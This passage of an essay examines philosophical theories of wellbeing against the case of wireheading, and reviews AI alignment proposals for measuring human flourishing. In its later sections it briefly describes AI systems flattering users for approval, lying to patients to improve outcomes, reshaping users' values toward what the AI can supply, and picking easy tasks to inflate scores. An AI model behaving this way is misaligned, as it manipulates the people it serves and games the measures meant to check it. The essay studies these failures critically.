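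A more skilful surgeon could create a love of dull days that passes most of these tests. It might bring joy, fit with everything else the person cares about, and fade if the days became harmful. Only its origin would then count against it. Since Raibley judges people by their overall resemblance to the model, one bad origin might not outweigh 40 years of functioning well. He also has to explain why resembling this model is good for someone who doesn't want to resemble it. He answers that health, happiness and good judgement enable people to realize their values, whatever those are. This works well for someone with ambitious values, but less well for someone who wants only to lie still.

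### Enjoying something worthwhile

In hybrid theories, a person benefits only when a response, such as enjoyment or desire, has a suitable object. On one version that Raibley describes, people benefit from enjoying things such as knowledge, achievement, beauty and friendship. On another, they benefit from wanting these things and getting them. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of discovery and joy.

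Suppose we rate each life from 0 to 1 for how much of these goods it contains, and multiply that rating by how good the life feels. The table compares the result with the score from an account that counts only the goods, rated out of 10. Its third row describes someone who sees their friends less and works less, but has an implant that makes whatever remains feel like a 10.

| Life | Feeling | Share of worthwhile goods | Hybrid total over 40 years | Goods alone over 40 years |
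|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 6 | 0.7 | 168 | 280 |
| A permanent pleasure implant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer goods, with amplified enjoyment | 10 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| A dull life, with standards altered to welcome it | 5 | 0.2 | 40 | 80 |

Both accounts rank the pure implant last, because no amount of pleasure can make up for having nothing worthwhile to enjoy. But the hybrid account ranks the amplified life above the ordinary one. That may be the right answer, since many people would give up a few evenings with friends to enjoy the others much more. But if feeling had no upper limit, a strong enough feeling could, under the same formula, make up for losing nearly all of one's friends. A life with a share of only 0.05 and a feeling rated 100 would also total 200.

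The opposite problem is that the formula gives no value to a warm bath, which most people find worth having even though it involves no knowledge, achievement or friendship. Mathison argues that hybrid theories also give an implausible account of what makes life go badly. If a good needs both enjoyment and a worthwhile object, one might expect a harm to need both suffering and something bad that the suffering is about, but a headache is bad for the person who has it even if it isn't about anything.

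Raibley objects that hybrid theories don't explain what the worthwhile things have in common. Defenders of these theories can reply that the things are all excellent, or good in themselves. But if that means people have reason to pursue these things regardless of what they care about, hybrid theories again rely on the mysterious facts about value that response-based definitions avoid.

### A list of goods

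According to objective-list theories, knowledge, achievement, the appreciation of beauty and true friendship benefit even people who neither want nor enjoy them. On this view, neither the pure implant nor the dull life counts as a good life, however much the person approves of it. The view also explains what the woman with the red button is missing.

Many lists also include pleasure, since it would be strange if enjoying one's life made no difference to how good it is. Whether the implant still ranks below ordinary life then depends on how the items combine. If we add feeling to the other goods, a year of ordinary life scores 6 + 7 = 13 and a year with the implant scores 10. An implant that scored 14 would rank first again. To prevent this, a list theorist has to limit how much pleasure can count, or hold that pleasure can't make up for a total lack of friendship.

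Railton objects that a person's good must have some connection with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. An account of value without this connection would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". For example, someone might tell a contented hermit that his life is going badly because he has no friends. But if he has thought about it and would find friends a nuisance, it is hard to see how having them would benefit him.

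The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) points out that hedonists can't use this objection, because they also overrule people who care more about truth than happiness. This is a fair answer to a hedonist. A desire theorist can still raise the objection, but must then accept whatever a surgeon makes people want.

An account that lists what is valuable needs a way to choose the items. The obvious method is to include what nearly everyone cares about after living with it for a while, which would put friendship near the top and leave out counting blades of grass. But if friendship is on the list *because* people care about it, the list still defines value by people's responses, using everyone's instead of one person's. This protects an individual whose standards a surgeon has changed, since nobody else's have changed, but it wouldn't protect a whole society that had undergone the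 procedure, because a list based on its new standards would include dull days.

A list theorist could rule out future revisions to the list and keep the answers people give today. This fixes people's present dispositions as the standard, and it raises Vallentyne's question of whether friendship would then be good because of anyone's response. Alternatively, the theorist could say that people's agreement is only evidence that friendship is good, just as agreement among witnesses is evidence of what happened. That makes the theory fully objective and explains why altering people wouldn't alter what is good. But the theorist must then explain what people have detected, and how. Nobody has an explanation that most philosophers accept, but those who reject the list have to say that nothing is wrong with a society that has happily given up friendship.

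### Recording people's reasons

Most research on aligning AI with human values avoids these questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The review found its papers by following citations to four influential ones, mostly about training models on people's preferences, so a high figure for preferences was likely. Its annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, the review covers much of the work behind today's chatbots.

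*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing preferences with "thick models of value", which record why people choose as they do. A preference ordering doesn't show whether a user scrolls to keep up with friends or out of compulsion. Economists have tried to correct preferences by requiring full information or excluding choices made under addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what counts as full information or addiction already requires a view about what is good for people.

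One recommended method defines values as criteria people use to make choices and that aren't merely a means to something else. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may turn out to care whether the girl can consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and an algorithm combines these judgements into a graph showing which values people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

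This seems a good way to get past slogans, but the definition doesn't exclude wireheading. A person who chooses futures by how blissful they are uses a criterion that isn't a means to anything else, so bliss qualifies as a value just as friendship does. The judgements about wisdom would probably rank bliss low, because most participants don't want an implant. But these are still people's judgements, and participants whose standards had changed would produce a different graph.

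Edelman and colleagues also propose using such values to pay companies. An AI intermediary would represent thousands of customers and pay each supplier according to how much the supplier had helped them flourish by their own values. A fitness company would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of their subscriptions. But suppose a chatbot company receives £10 a year for each user who has the close relationships they value. It could help lonely users make friends, which is slow and often fails, or it could lead them to value closeness with a chatbot, which it can supply to everyone. Yudkowsky's AI faces the same choice between producing X and making its programmer want Y. Edelman and colleagues want to distinguish changes in values that people would endorse on reflection from changes caused by manipulation, but they leave open how to measure benefits while resisting manipulation.

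### Measuring whether people flourish

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues don't choose between pleasure, fulfilled desires, a list of goods and the exercise of virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. They expect these to support one another, so that virtues help people achieve goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. They would remove harmful training text and select text that shows people living well. They would also train models on interactions long enough for a model to learn when to resist a passing impulse that conflicts with a user's stated aims.

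The four theories often agree about ordinary life but disagree about the implant, so a system's evaluation of the implant depends largely on how it combines their scores.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to combine seven dimensions of a good life in a single measure: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith. Its benchmark uses 1,229 questions to test how well AI models support these dimensions, and other language models judge the answers. The final score is the geometric mean of the seven scores (the seventh root of their product), so a very low score on one dimension drags down the total.

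The benchmark rates AI models, but applying its formula to lives shows how it would treat wireheading. If the implant life scores 10 for happiness, health and financial stability and 1 for the other four dimensions, its ordinary average is 4.9, but its geometric mean is only 2.7, far below that of a life that scores 6 on everything. The same formula would give a total of 0 to an atheist who scores 8 on six dimensions and 0 for faith, so whoever chooses the dimensions has a great deal of power over the result.

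Laukkonen and colleagues note that such benchmarks mostly test single answers. They want studies that track users' mood, loneliness, independence, resilience and mastery of skills over time. They also suggest short-term signs of later flourishing, because such studies are slow. These signs include whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, and whether an AI helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone.

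Measures based on how people feel, like the questionnaires in Kirk's study, would not detect a successful implant. Skills are harder to fake because a researcher can take the AI away and see whether the person can still do the task. An AI could raise people's scores on that test by choosing easy tasks, but not by making them content.

But Laukkonen and colleagues worry about paternalism, so they also want users to decide for themselves what flourishing means. If users choose which skills count, someone with altered standards can choose none. Letting researchers choose makes the test safer from tampering, but it may then measure a life that the user doesn't want.

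### Outcomes instead of approval

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should serve people's aspirations and not their flaws. They would train AI for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt it to local values only where those limits allow. Developers would judge a business plan by whether the business survived and medical advice by whether the patient recovered, not by whether users liked the answer. They argue that an outcome, unlike a rater, "cannot be flattered", though they admit that AI systems may exploit the gap between an outcome and its measurement.

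Judging advice by its outcomes is reliable when the outcome is a bankruptcy or a broken leg, and it would have helped with the chatbots that learned to flatter users for a thumbs-up. It is less reliable when the outcome is a state of the user's mind. Kazeev and Phan would judge personal advice partly by its psychological results, but a wireheading implant would also produce excellent psychological results. The person's relationships would be a better test, provided that someone checked that the relationships existed instead of relying on the person's own report.

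Kazeev and Phan themselves notice a related danger. People who overestimate their chances often try harder, so an AI trained on outcomes might learn to lie to patients about a treatment so that they complete it. They respond by making honesty a limit on what the AI may do rather than a benefit to weigh against others. The AI may choose what to emphasize, but it may not state a falsehood, however much good that would do. This would rule out an experience machine that deceived its users and a hidden manipulator who kept people happy with false beliefs.

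Kazeev and Phan's four standards wouldn't rule out wireheading that is performed honestly. Kazeev and Phan defend the standards partly by saying that almost any goal requires them, and permanent bliss is a goal too. They also let the user's goal determine which outcome counts and leave contested goals to local values. Suppose a well-informed adult asks for a lawful implant because they want to feel as good as possible for the rest of their life. An accurate, honest and competent AI could explain the operation truthfully and perform it perfectly.
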